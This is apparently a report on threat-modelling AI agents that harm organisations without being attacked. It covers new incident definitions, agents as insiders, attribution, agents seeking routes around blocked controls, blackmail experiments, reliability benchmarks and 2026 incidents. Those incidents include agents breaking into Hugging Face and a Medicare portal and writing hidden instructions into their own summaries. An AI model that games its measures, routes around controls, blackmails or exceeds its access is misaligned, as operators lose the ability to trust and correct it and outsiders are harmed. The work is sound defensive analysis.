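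According to OWASP's announcement, the entry includes misalignment, which requires no attacker, so it covers an agent that nobody has attacked. Snyk's lesson is still a fair illustration, since a planted document can cause an agent to start misbehaving, but a reader who saw only that lesson would understand the risk too narrowly.

An operator who takes "rogue" to mean "compromised" will look for an intrusion, revoke the agent's keys and restore a clean copy. But nobody broke into the invoice agent, and the clean copy has the same instructions and favours speed just as much. The operator might even close the case because the search found nothing.

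The joint guidance on agents from ASD's ACSC and its partners avoids this confusion, at least in one place. Its example of specification gaming is an agent that disables security updates to protect its uptime, which involves no attacker. The guidance addresses organisations that use agents as well as those that build them, and NSA, one of the six agencies behind it, encourages users of such services, including those in the defence sector, to adopt the guidance's mitigations. So even before October, the gap that Anthropic described was in NIST's documents, not in government guidance as a whole.

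### A definition for incidents without an attacker

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA created a separate definition for incidents involving an agent that nobody has attacked, which they call "SI control incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agencies define an SI agent in nearly the same words that CAISI used for an AI agent in January, so the definition isn't limited to future systems.

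A control incident has three elements:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor any adversary directed them.
- They compromise a policy, control or security measure, explicit or implicit, that the operator imposed to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight.

The word "implicit" extends the newer definition to limits that nobody wrote down, which the policy half of the older definition may well miss. The agencies say that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. But a control incident need not involve information security, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders.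 The case of the agent that pays correct bills early could count as a control incident, although CAISI's class from January would have missed it.

The new definition excludes prompt injection and backdoors because the agencies regard the resulting actions as instructed by the attacker. This makes it almost the reverse of the conventional threat model, in which every listed threat involves an attacker.

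The cases from earlier in the report show where the two definitions part company.

| Case | Older definition: jeopardises information without lawful authority | Older definition: violates a policy | October definition: uninstructed, against an explicit or implicit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waived delivery records | Integrity suffers; authority disputed | Only if a security or acceptable-use policy restricts waivers | Depends on whether the speed target was an instruction |
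| Deleted mail | Information is lost, but the user asked for deletion | Only if a policy protects the messages | Probably not |
| Calendar message | No clear harm to information | Only if a policy forbids contact | Yes, if the operator withheld email on purpose and the message matters |
| Inferred salaries | Confidentiality disputed | Only if a policy covers inferred data | Probably, unless the user asked for the figure |
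| Deleted backups | Availability at risk; authority disputed | Yes, if a policy requires backups | Probably |

The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply to the waived delivery records. Nobody told the agent to pay for goods that never arrived, but the operator did select it for closing invoices fast, so waiving too freely could be either an uninstructed action or an instruction carried out to excess. If the operator's choice of measure counts as direction, much specification gaming falls outside the definition and would fit neither kind of incident. The mention of implicit policies suggests that the agencies would want to include it, but they don't say so.

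The word "significant" is also a problem, because small losses can add up. No one would consider any one of the invoice agent's three bad payments a month an incident. The year's total might count as one, but a team that judges each event separately will never add them up. The agencies leave severity scores to future work.

The new definition has the advantage of not depending on motive. An operator needs to show only that the agent acted against a limit and that nobody directed it to do so, not that it was pursuing speed. This helps because a single approval rarely reveals its cause. But it also makes the category broad, since a random error that releases a large payment might qualify even though no misaligned objective caused it.

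The operator still has to rule out an attacker, which can be hard if the evidence is gone. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary of all ten practices, lists what the agencies want organisations to keep: time-stamped logs that resist tampering, the agent's tool calls, its reasoning traces, and the actions that controls rejected. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the agent's should cross-check them. With these records, an investigator could at least search the Acme invoice for hidden text and see whether the agent had taken any notice of it.

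### Who the October guidance is for

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They add that the practices "may also apply to deployers", so the company with the invoice agent is at the edge of the intended audience. The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether somebody designed and deployed an agent reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

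The recommended controls reflect that audience. The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, to restrict network access to an approved list, and to prevent agents from copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Their other measures include canaries, traps that reveal when an agent has left its boundaries. These controls are sensible for an agent that might break out of a test environment. The invoice agent never leaves its boundaries, so it would not trigger a canary.

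Other practices would apply better to an agent that nobody has attacked. The agencies want developers to give each agent clear instructions about the scope of its task and to monitor its reasoning as well as its outputs. A monitor that read the invoice agent's reasoning might find "no reply from the warehouse, waiving to avoid delay" sixty times in a month. The agencies' advice on recovery also fits a misaligned objective closely. After an incident during training, developers should not repair the model in a way that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect next time. An operator who punished the invoice agent only for waivers that an auditor had caught would be making its waivers harder to detect.

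In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga objects that the guidance's definition leaves out prompt injection and backdoors, and that the guidance is not written for organisations harmed by somebody else's agent. The point about victims is sound, but the one about prompt injection is weaker, because an attacker who hijacks an agent to steal data or money normally causes a cybersecurity incident under the older definition.

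His remaining objection is the most useful for operators. The agencies call for monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but they don't mention the identities and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts on other systems. He recommends keeping records in those other systems, out of the agent's reach, and treating the agent's own account of its actions as a claim that needs checking. Mitiga sells security services, but the advice holds for the invoice company because the false approvals would show in the payment system's log and the warehouse's records, which the agent doesn't write.

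### What NIST plans to do about its own guide

NIST has since accepted that its incident guidance needs to change. Its notice *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, and lists updating SP 800-61 among the next steps.

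According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering splitting the update into two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines for this work.

Anthropic could fairly take the plan as support, since a Part B would be unnecessary if the present guide already dealt with these cases well. But the division would also put the unattacked agent outside cybersecurity, with ordinary malfunctions. It would be hard to use, too, because when the warehouse reports that goods never arrived, the company doesn't yet know whether it is dealing with a hijack and so can't tell which part applies. Its existing tools may not help it decide. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants warned that conventional monitoring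 of networks, devices and identities may miss both prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour.

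## Why count a misaligned objective as a security risk?

NIST's possible Part B would place risks from an agent that no one has attacked outside cybersecurity, but some researchers count them as security risks. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) sorts threats into four groups: prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), attacks on a model's training data or inputs, misuse by criminals, and risks that arise within the agent itself, such as a goal that differs from the user's intent. Classifying the last group as a security threat doesn't by itself justify doing so, but four arguments could, in addition to the one from quiet failures.

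### The same harm from a different cause

A misaligned agent, like a thief, can harm what security is meant to protect, such as the company's money and the secrecy of its suppliers' contract prices. A rival that gets the price list can undercut the company, whether a thief copied the file or the agent sent it out to speed up a negotiation. Under the argument from effects, a plan to protect the price list should therefore cover both.

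Leaving out a cause can also distort spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leak would cost the company $300,000, and that each year a thief has a 2% chance of leaking the list and the agent has a 3% chance. Splitting the list so that no single account can read all of it would prevent both kinds of leak and cost $10,000 a year. The company would turn this down if it counted only the thief, because the expected saving would be $6,000 a year. Counting the agent as well raises the expected saving to $15,000, which justifies the cost.

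One objection is that causing the same harm as an attacker doesn't make something a security risk. A flood in the server room destroys the same ledgers as a saboteur, yet nobody treats it as an attack. If equal harm were enough, security would also have to cover typing errors and worn-out disks, and the word would mean little more than "things that go wrong".

Security already covers floods, at least under NIST's broad definition of a threat, and many companies keep backups in another building partly for that reason. The argument requires only that a misaligned agent be a security risk, not that it be an attacker. Still, two threats that do equal harm can need different defences. Pumps, for example, help against flooding but not against sabotage. Recovery plans and limits on how much a single event can destroy help against both.

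The argument from effects justifies using the same limits and recovery measures for misaligned objectives as for attacks. It doesn't settle whether preventing the harm is more like protecting against a natural hazard or against a deliberate adversary.

### The agent as an insider

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access will cause harm, such as a clerk who pays fake invoices from his brother-in-law. Like the clerk, the invoice agent has valid keys to the payment system, has read enough company mail to identify which checks are slow, and issues approvals that staff rely on. Companies already plan for insider threats from employees, so by this argument they should include the agent in those plans.

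A misaligned agent fits the US government's definitions of insider risk, which don't require malice. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo mostly from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reduces these definitions to two elements: the insider has authorised access and uses it in a way that can do damage, "wittingly or unwittingly". *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a comparison of human and AI insiders, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and notes that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person".

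The comparison with human insiders holds best for access. Organisations deploy AI systems largely because they can process more data than people, so these systems need wide access. Employees also tend to keep old permissions when they change roles, which security staff call privilege creep. An agent could accumulate access in much the same way if someone granted it one more folder each time it got stuck. The comparison also holds for timing. Most known human insiders became threats after they were hired, and Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI system could also change after deployment, for instance because well-meaning developers keep editing its prompts.

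Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This claim is too strong, for at least three reasons.

An agent lacks most of the reasons an employee has to behave. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), an article by a law firm, lists what restrains people: training, discipline, social taboos, fines, prison and the loss of a licence. A company can't threaten an agent with dismissal as it could a dishonest clerk, because the agent has no salary or reputation to lose. It also has none of the debts or grievances that a personnel officer might look for. The operator can prohibit behaviour in the agent's instructions, but in Anthropic's experiment with simulated companies, telling models not to blackmail anyone reduced blackmail without eliminating it.

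Copies of an agent also share one disposition. A company that requires two clerks to sign each payment relies on their being different people. If each clerk independently approves a bad invoice 5% of the time, both will approve it only 0.25% of the time. A second copy of the invoice agent, with the same model and instructions, may approve nearly everything the first one approved, which would leave the rate close to 5%. But copies don't always act alike. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of recent incidents, reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents drawn from one OpenAI model joined an attack in July. Those that joined were exchanging messages, so a shared disposition was not the only thing that brought them together.

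The remaining difference favours the defender, who can test an agent offline. Martin and Mercer think it might be possible to evaluate a language model in a day, given enough resources, whereas judging a person reliably takes much longer. The company could test its agent on a thousand invented invoices overnight, but it could hardly do the same to a clerk without the clerk noticing.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) disputes the value of such tests. It describes an "agentic insider threat" that no evaluation before deployment can detect, because by definition the agent behaves correctly under evaluation. Many misaligned agents will not fit that definition. The invoice agent, for example, would probably waive checks in a test that included slow replies from the warehouse. A test fails if it leaves out the conditions that trigger the misbehaviour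 or if the agent behaves differently when the material looks artificial. Tests can also overstate the risk, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that misbehaviour in a contrived experiment need not carry over to deployment.

It is less clear how hard an AI insider is to find. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, predicts that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones because they can take in more information and learn how to avoid detection. That may be true of an agent that hides its actions. But the invoice agent hides nothing, and the payment system logs every approval, so an auditor might find its habit faster than she would find the clerk's relative.

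A personnel officer could fairly say that these differences ruin the comparison. Most existing insider programmes, as Pistillo and colleagues admit, apply to "a person" or to personnel, and much of their work is vetting people's lives and noticing when they become resentful. Calling the agent an insider might lead a company to look for betrayal when it should be checking how it counts closed invoices.

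However, insider programmes also deal with careless staff, who have no malicious motive to detect. Their measures include giving people only the documents they need, separating the power to order from the power to pay, monitoring how people use their access, and being able to cut it off quickly. None of these measures depends on knowing why someone might cause harm. The company can apply them to the agent, as long as a person or a different kind of model gives the second approval and the company uses testing in place of deterrence.

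### When the evidence doesn't show the cause

As with the Acme approval, the payment log can look the same after a prompt injection, a planted backdoor or a misaligned objective. A defender might plan to send hijacks to the security team and misaligned objectives to the engineers, but if the rest of the evidence doesn't show the cause either, the defender can't decide which team should handle the incident. According to the argument from attribution, one plan should therefore cover all three, at least until somebody knows the cause.

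*Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), a short talk based on research Ngo did at OpenAI, makes a related argument. People who study AI risk usually separate misuse, in which humans use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which the AI does harm on its own. Ngo proposes dropping the distinction. Once AI systems act as agents, someone who misuses one will tell it to do something by itself, so misuse and misalignment become "identical in many ways except for the very first bit", the human's instruction. For example, a dishonest supplier's hidden text might tell the invoice agent to waive the delivery check, or the agent might waive it to save time. Either way, the supplier gets paid for goods that never arrived.

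Ngo adds that the technical work on alignment and security overlaps. Detecting an agent that behaves well only until circumstances change is much the same problem as detecting a model with a backdoor, because in both cases certain inputs set off a radical change in behaviour. Monitoring what users ask of an AI system and monitoring what the system does also need similar equipment. He offered the talk as a provocation, and his main concern was groups of humans and AI systems grabbing power, a far greater harm than unpaid invoices, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the harm.

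*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) shows what can go wrong when a defender guesses the cause of a failure. In its opening scenario, a company's reports to its board start to include customers' identification numbers, in breach of its privacy rules. The company assumes the model is at fault and retrains it. The numbers disappear for one reporting cycle and then return, because the real cause is a false policy document in the agents' shared memory. The researchers also gave an existing attribution method the logs of 64 cases in which planted memories had caused harm, and it attributed all 64 to the model.

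Every case behind that striking result was an attack, so it doesn't show how often the method would make the opposite mistake. The method also came from work on ordinary failures, where it and two companion methods reach an accuracy of only 53.5%. Ahad and colleagues also prove that for any series of logs from an agent with a poisoned memory, some misaligned agent with a clean memory could have produced the same series. This shows only that both explanations are possible, and one may still be far more likely than the other.

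A bad entry in an agent's memory doesn't prove an attack, either. Anthropic notes that the agent's own mistaken inference and planted content "both produce the same failure".

Investigators often lack the records they need. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) explains that developers may not foresee which software calls will matter in an investigation, or may switch off full logging because it slows the system or raises privacy concerns. Sometimes another organisation holds the evidence. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face could see what the agents attacking it in July were doing, but their traffic did not identify OpenAI as the source. Hugging Face and OpenAI were each investigating, and the source was identified only when their investigations connected.

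Even a developer with full access to its own logs may find it harder to establish why an agent acted than to identify who acted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first described its models' intrusions into outside companies as more of an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic's later account, which covers a fourth incident, also uses the labels "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Lemieux and Abouzeid treat these labels as names for patterns of behaviour, and they keep evidence that an agent acted separate from evidence of why it did.

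The best reply to this argument is that the right fix depends on the cause. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that operators may retrain a model when they need to quarantine its memory, which is the mistake in the board-report scenario. A plan that treats all causes alike would make such mistakes more likely. The evidence also sometimes reveals the cause. Ahad and colleagues' own counterfactual test, which looks for the stored entry that changed the outcome, identified it with 87.5% accuracy and no false alarms. *AgentTracer* (2026) presents a method for determining whether a given event, such as a file deletion, came from prompt injection, and for reconstructing the attack if it did.

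These methods help, but they depend on logs and access that an investigator may not have. *AgentTracer* requires logs of the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and its tool use, and assumes that the attacker can't alter them. Even if it rules out prompt injection, the cause could still be a backdoor or a misaligned objective. An investigator with access to the model's internals could look further, although *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) advises treating the findings as indicators, not automatic proof. A company that rents its model from a developer usually can't access the internals.

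More importantly, a company can contain the harm before it knows the cause. If the warehouse reports that Acme's goods never arrived, the company can suspend the agent's ability to make payments, hold the invoices the agent has approved and save the logs. It doesn't need to choose among the different fixes until afterwards.

| Cause | Lasting cure |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Stop text in invoices from acting as instructions; block the sender |
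| Planted memory | Delete the false entry; restrict who can add to the memory |
| Backdoor | Replace the model |
| Misaligned objective | Change the measure or instructions that reward speed, or retrain the model; then test again |

Investigators can reach the last row only if the plan includes it. *AI Forensics* lists root causes including data poisoning, backdoors, prompt injection, jailbreaks, supply-chain tampering and model drift. The list omits an uncompromised model that pursues the wrong goal, even though it is meant to avoid assuming that every incident has an adversary. An investigator using that list for the invoice agent might settle on drift, even if the agent had favoured speed since its first day. The attribution argument therefore supports detecting and containing the threats together, but not treating them as one threat throughout.

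### What the agent does when something blocks it

Security engineers assume an adversary because an adversary reacts to defenses. If a company locks one door, a burglar tries the next, so the building is only as secure as its weakest entrance. Random faults don't react to defenses, so replacing a worn-out disk doesn't cause the backup to fail instead.

A control may prevent less harm from an agent with a misaligned objective than from random errors. Suppose there are ten ways to get an invoice paid without proof of delivery, and the company closes nine of them. This would prevent 90% of bad payments if they came from random errors spread evenly over the ten. But an agent that is looking for a way to get invoices paid may switch to the tenth, and the company may prevent almost none.

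Like the burglar, a goal-directed agent may look for another route when one is blocked. If the company stops the invoice agent from waiving the delivery record, the agent might accept flimsy proof instead, such as a supplier's email. If the company forbids that too, the agent might reclassify the goods as services, which have no delivery record. Engineers would then have to consider the routes still open to the agent as well as its error rate. Anthropic argues that this problem barely existed for traditional software "because software does not pursue objectives".

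For this to happen, four things must be true of the agent:

- Its behaviour favours some result, such as closed invoices, across a range of situations.
- It receives a sign that a route has failed, such as an error message or a missing reply.
- It can work out alternatives and try them.
- At least one alternative lies within its reach.

Ordinary agent software meets most of the four conditions, none of which requires malice or awareness. The program around the model feeds back the result of each step and, as Anthropic describes it, keeps the model working until the task is done. A satellite navigation app similarly finds another route to the destination when a road closes, without any desire to get there. DLA Piper explains even a model's written plan for blackmail as the continuation that best fits the patterns in its training data, rather than the result of an instinct for self-preservation.

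Lemieux and Abouzeid reach a similar position through sociology. In 1938 Robert Merton argued that when a society stresses a goal more than the legitimate means of reaching it, some people "innovate" by substituting their own means. Later sociologists added that the illegitimate means must be available. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply this idea to the situations agents face and make no claim about agents' minds. In each of the three groups of incidents they examine closely, an agent had a goal, found the permitted route blocked by something like a firewall, a denied request or a missing file, and took another route. They also cite a laboratory's finding that agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks probed public data services for weaknesses after normal retrieval failed.

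Lemieux and Abouzeid's cases can't show how often agents react this way, because an agent that stops at an obstacle seldom makes the news. They say their record is skewed towards disclosed cases with visible misbehaviour.

A sceptic might add that software normally tries another route when one fails. If one server doesn't answer, a well-designed program contacts a second, and no one calls the program an adversary. This persistence is also much of what the company is paying for, since an agent that gave up at the first missing receipt would be of little use.

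The program with two servers, however, tries only routes that somebody listed, and an engineer can inspect the list beforehand. An agent can devise a route that nobody listed, as with the message hidden in a calendar invitation. The defender therefore has to search for routes in advance, just as she would against a thief. She may not have to search as hard, because an agent might give up after three attempts, while a thief with a fortune at stake would spend months. Testing can show how persistent a particular agent is.

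A misaligned objective also has a remedy that wouldn't deter a dishonest supplier, who would still want the money. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend "sanctioned exits", permitted ways out of a task that an agent can't finish by legitimate means. When the agent refers an invoice to a person, the company could count that invoice as closed. The agent would then score no better by accepting flimsy proof, so it would have less reason to accept it.

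This argument comes closest of the four to answering the flood objection, but it doesn't cover every misaligned agent. An agent might waive too many checks, then wait once it loses the power to waive them. Its objective is misaligned, but in practice it behaves like a faulty part. An operator can find out which kind of agent it has by closing a route in a test and watching what the agent does next.

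### Ranking a threat without an attacker

No company can deal with every threat, so security teams rank them, usually by likelihood and harm. They often judge likelihood by asking what an attack would cost and what the attacker would gain. Anthropic reasons this way about attacks on agents. It says most attackers still make more money from phishing and ransomware, but expects that to change as agents gain access to more valuable things.

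The team can't apply this reasoning to a misaligned objective, because nobody pays for the attack and only a few lucky suppliers profit from it. *A Systematic Survey* lists the attacker's position as "None" and the attacker's knowledge as "N/A" in its standard threat description for the agentic insider. A threat the team can't rank tends to go to the bottom of the list, or to the top if the person responsible has recently read about a frightening case.

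But motive is only one way to estimate how often something will happen. Insurers price flood cover even though floods have no motive. Criminology offers a precedent closer to security. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe routine activity theory, which takes the supply of likely offenders as given and explains crime by whether a suitable target lacks a capable guardian.

The operator of an agent can measure its behaviour directly. Suppose a company stages 500 invoices for goods that never arrived, and the agent pays 15 of them, or 3%. If the agent receives 100 such invoices in a real month, averaging $800 each, the expected loss is $2,400. Suppose the company also expects one invoice a month to carry hidden instructions, 5% of these attacks to succeed, and each success to cost $30,000. The expected loss from these attacks is $1,500 a month. The misaligned objective therefore ranks higher by expected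 loss, although one successful injection costs far more than one wrongly paid invoice.

The ranking is uncertain. With 15 bad payments in 500 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.7% to 4.9%, which puts the monthly loss between about $1,400 and $3,900. At the lower end, prompt injection would rank first. The figures for injection are even less certain, since they depend on how many criminals attempt it.

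An operator can't simply apply published rates of unsanctioned actions to its own agent. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Those agents were working on cybersecurity tasks and had deliberately been given internet access, so the figure is little help in predicting how an agent will treat a missing delivery record. For the same reason, the company would have to measure again after changing its own agent's model, instructions or tools.

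The agent's workarounds also make it harder to measure whether a control works. If the company blocks waivers and then counts only waivers, it will record a success even though the agent now accepts emailed promises instead. The company needs to count every invoice paid without delivery.

Measured rates are least useful for rare disasters. If an agent did nothing terrible in 500 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would be alarming for an action that could bankrupt the company. Lowering that bound to a comfortable level would take many thousands of realistic trials. For such actions, the company would do better to rank risks by the size of the possible loss, and to remove the agent's permission or require a person's approval without waiting for a measured rate.

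## How often do agents cause security harm without being attacked?

A company can test its own agent by staging 500 invoices. The evidence about agents in general comes from experiments, repeated benchmark runs, surveys and incident reports. None of it directly measures how often agents in ordinary use harm the organisations that run them.

### Experiments that put an agent under pressure

The blackmail results mentioned earlier come from Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment (Lynch et al., 2025). As DLA Piper summarises it, the researchers placed 16 leading models in fictional companies. They gave each model a harmless business goal, sometimes as vague as serving American interests, along with invented sensitive information and tools for sending email. They then had the company change direction so that its plans conflicted with the model's goal, or prepare to replace the model.

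Every model showed some form of harmful behaviour. This included blackmail, corporate espionage and, at the extreme, allowing a fictional executive to die. Either a conflict of goals or the threat of replacement was enough to produce such behaviour. When neither was present, the models behaved acceptably.

That comparison makes the study useful for a threat model. No attacker had hidden instructions in the models' mail or planted a backdoor, so the study shows that an uncompromised model can misuse confidential information to pursue a goal. It also shows that this behaviour depends on the situation.

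The experiment can't show how often agents cause harm in practice, because the researchers built the situation and left the models no ethical way to reach the goal. To estimate that, an operator also needs to know how often its agent will meet such a conflict, which the experiment didn't measure. If, to use invented numbers, an agent does harm in half of all such conflicts, it will do harm once in 2,000 tasks when one task in 1,000 contains a conflict, but only once in 200,000 when one task in 100,000 does.

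Critics call the scenarios contrived, and DLA Piper reports two versions of this criticism. The first is that the models were playing a role, because their training data contains a lot of science fiction about rogue AI systems. The second compares the scenario to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown in the first act must go off later. The invented correspondence mentioned an affair, and a model may have used it only because it was there.

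Both are good reasons to expect less blackmail in real offices, where an affair would be buried among thousands of dull messages. But an agent that is only playing a role still sends the email if its mail tool is real. Like a crash test, a contrived scenario can show how an agent fails, but not how often. A more serious limitation for the invoice company is that a blackmail victim knows about the harm as soon as the message arrives, so the study provides little evidence about agents whose harm looks like normal work.

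*AgentMisalignment*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is meant to be closer to normal work. Its nine evaluations measure propensity (what an agent tends to do) rather than capability (what it can do when pushed). They look for "intent misalignment", in which an agent spontaneously pursues goals that diverge from what its deployer intended. This is nearly the same as a misaligned objective. The evaluations also cover the agent's whole course of action, which matters because an invoice closed by skipping a check looks the same at the end as one closed properly.

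Intent misalignment correlated with model size in the benchmark, so a company shouldn't assume that a larger model will solve the problem. Agents given a personality through the prompt also showed widespread weaknesses. An invoice agent described as a relentless closer might therefore waive more checks than the same model described as a careful bookkeeper. The scores come from nine staged settings, so they can't be converted into a number of bad payments per month. CSIS adds that short benchmarks may miss behaviour that appears only with long-term goals or repeated interactions, as in experiments on goal drift.

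Live trials are somewhat less artificial. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, agents ran around the clock while most of the researchers tried to break them. The study's stated aim was to show that weaknesses exist, not to estimate failure rates. Still, some problems arose that nobody was trying to cause. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. Its owners needed several days to get the instruction right.

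The same trial also provides evidence that agents don't always try to exceed their task. The agents could schedule work for themselves but rarely did. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act on their own.

### Harm from agents that are merely unreliable

In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, filed in March 2026, five researchers told NIST that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat".

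NIST illustrated the risk from uncompromised models with specification gaming and misaligned objectives. The Princeton researchers respond that an agent can cause similar harm just by behaving differently from run to run. In their example, an airline's agent approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. They count this random enforcement of the airline's policy as a security vulnerability, and the airline is legally responsible for what the agent tells customers.

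Other weaknesses make this inconsistency more dangerous. Rephrasing a request can change what an agent does, and an airline can't control how its customers phrase things. Most agents can't predict which tasks they will get wrong, so they can't judge when to hand a task to a person. An ordinary accuracy score counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database each as one failure. If several agents share the work, one agent can rely on another's mistake. The researchers conclude that NIST should ask for reliability tests as well as protection against attackers.

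The filing relies on a study of 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports a later version of the study, which tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the paper uses only the other 26.

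Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of the instructions, changed the format of its data, and made its tools fail with a probability of 20%. They did not study attacks. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- consistency, which is whether the agent gets the same result, by the same steps and at the same cost;
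- robustness, which is whether it copes with faults, changed formats and rewordings;
- predictability, which is whether its stated confidence matches its success;
- safety, which is how often it breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are.

For example, if an agent succeeds at a task with frequency *p*, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. In the refund example, if approval is the right answer, *p* is 0.6 and the score is only 0.04.

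Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

The safety results were better. Recent models broke markedly fewer rules on the airline tasks, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The filing's heading that these threats "have not diminished with capability gains" is therefore too broad. It describes consistency fairly well, but agents have become less likely to break the rules an airline would care about most.

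Rare disasters are harder to judge. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a September 2026 survey, notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, and recommends measuring how an agent acts throughout a task, not just its final result. But running 26 airline tasks five times each gives only 130 runs, which is too few to rule out a rare disaster.

A single safety score can also hide serious violations. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent with minor violations in 10% of its runs scores 0.975, while an agent with serious violations in 1% of its runs scores higher, at 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues recognize the danger of averaging and leave safety out of their overall reliability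 score. An operator should also look at serious violations separately.

### Is unreliability the better name for the risk?

It's debatable whether random refunds are a security problem, but they become one when somebody exploits them. If the agent should refuse a refund but approves it 60% of the time, a customer who asks three times has a 94% chance of getting the money. Even without such a customer, the airline pays refunds it doesn't owe, which harms it just as the invoice agent's waivers harm its company.

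The filing's comparison with other industries is less convincing. It says aviation, nuclear power and similar fields treat internal failures as "first-class security concerns", but the standards it cites mostly deal with safety, meaning the protection of people and equipment from failures. They show that engineers take failures seriously even when there is no attacker, but not that handling those failures is a security team's job.

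Still, a row that covers only "misaligned objective" would be too narrow. Random errors can corrupt the same accounts, and they may well be more common. A company that looked only for an agent favouring speed could miss most of its bad payments.

Calling the whole risk "unreliability" would also overlook patterns in an agent's errors. Suppose one agent wrongly approves 5% of invoices at random, while another wrongly approves the same number but always picks invoices with slow checks. If the company runs every invoice five times, the speed-seeking agent will score better for consistency because its answers will stay the same, while the random agent's will vary.

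The remedies differ as well. If three copies of the random agent vote on each invoice, and their errors are independent, the rate of bad approvals falls from 5% to about 0.7%. Three copies of the speed-seeking agent would still approve the same bad invoices. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score well on their metrics "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

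The Princeton evidence therefore supports a broad threat-model entry for harm by uncompromised agents, with unreliability and misaligned objectives listed as separate causes. Testers can detect unreliability by repeating the same task, but to detect misaligned objectives they need to compare different tasks, such as processing invoices that are quick to check and invoices that are slow to check.

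### The incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 can show whether agents harm real organisations, which benchmarks can't. For each incident, the date somebody noticed it matters as much as the date it became public.

| What happened | When | Who noticed, and when | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during security tests | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | 30 July |
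| Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test | May | Google, by September | September |
| An OpenAI model used somebody's access key without permission while looking up earnings figures | 15 May | OpenAI, 25 May | 16 September |
| An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | The agency received an email on 10 September; the public learned in late September |
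| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July |
| An OpenAI model wrote unrelated instructions into its own task summaries | 18 July | OpenAI, 9 August | 16 September |
| Agents under evaluation read the records of several Indian organisations | Not disclosed | AI companies, during internal reviews | 15 October |

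The Medicare case is unusually well documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from those documents. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare statistics portal, where it got past the blocks and retrieved both public and non-public material.

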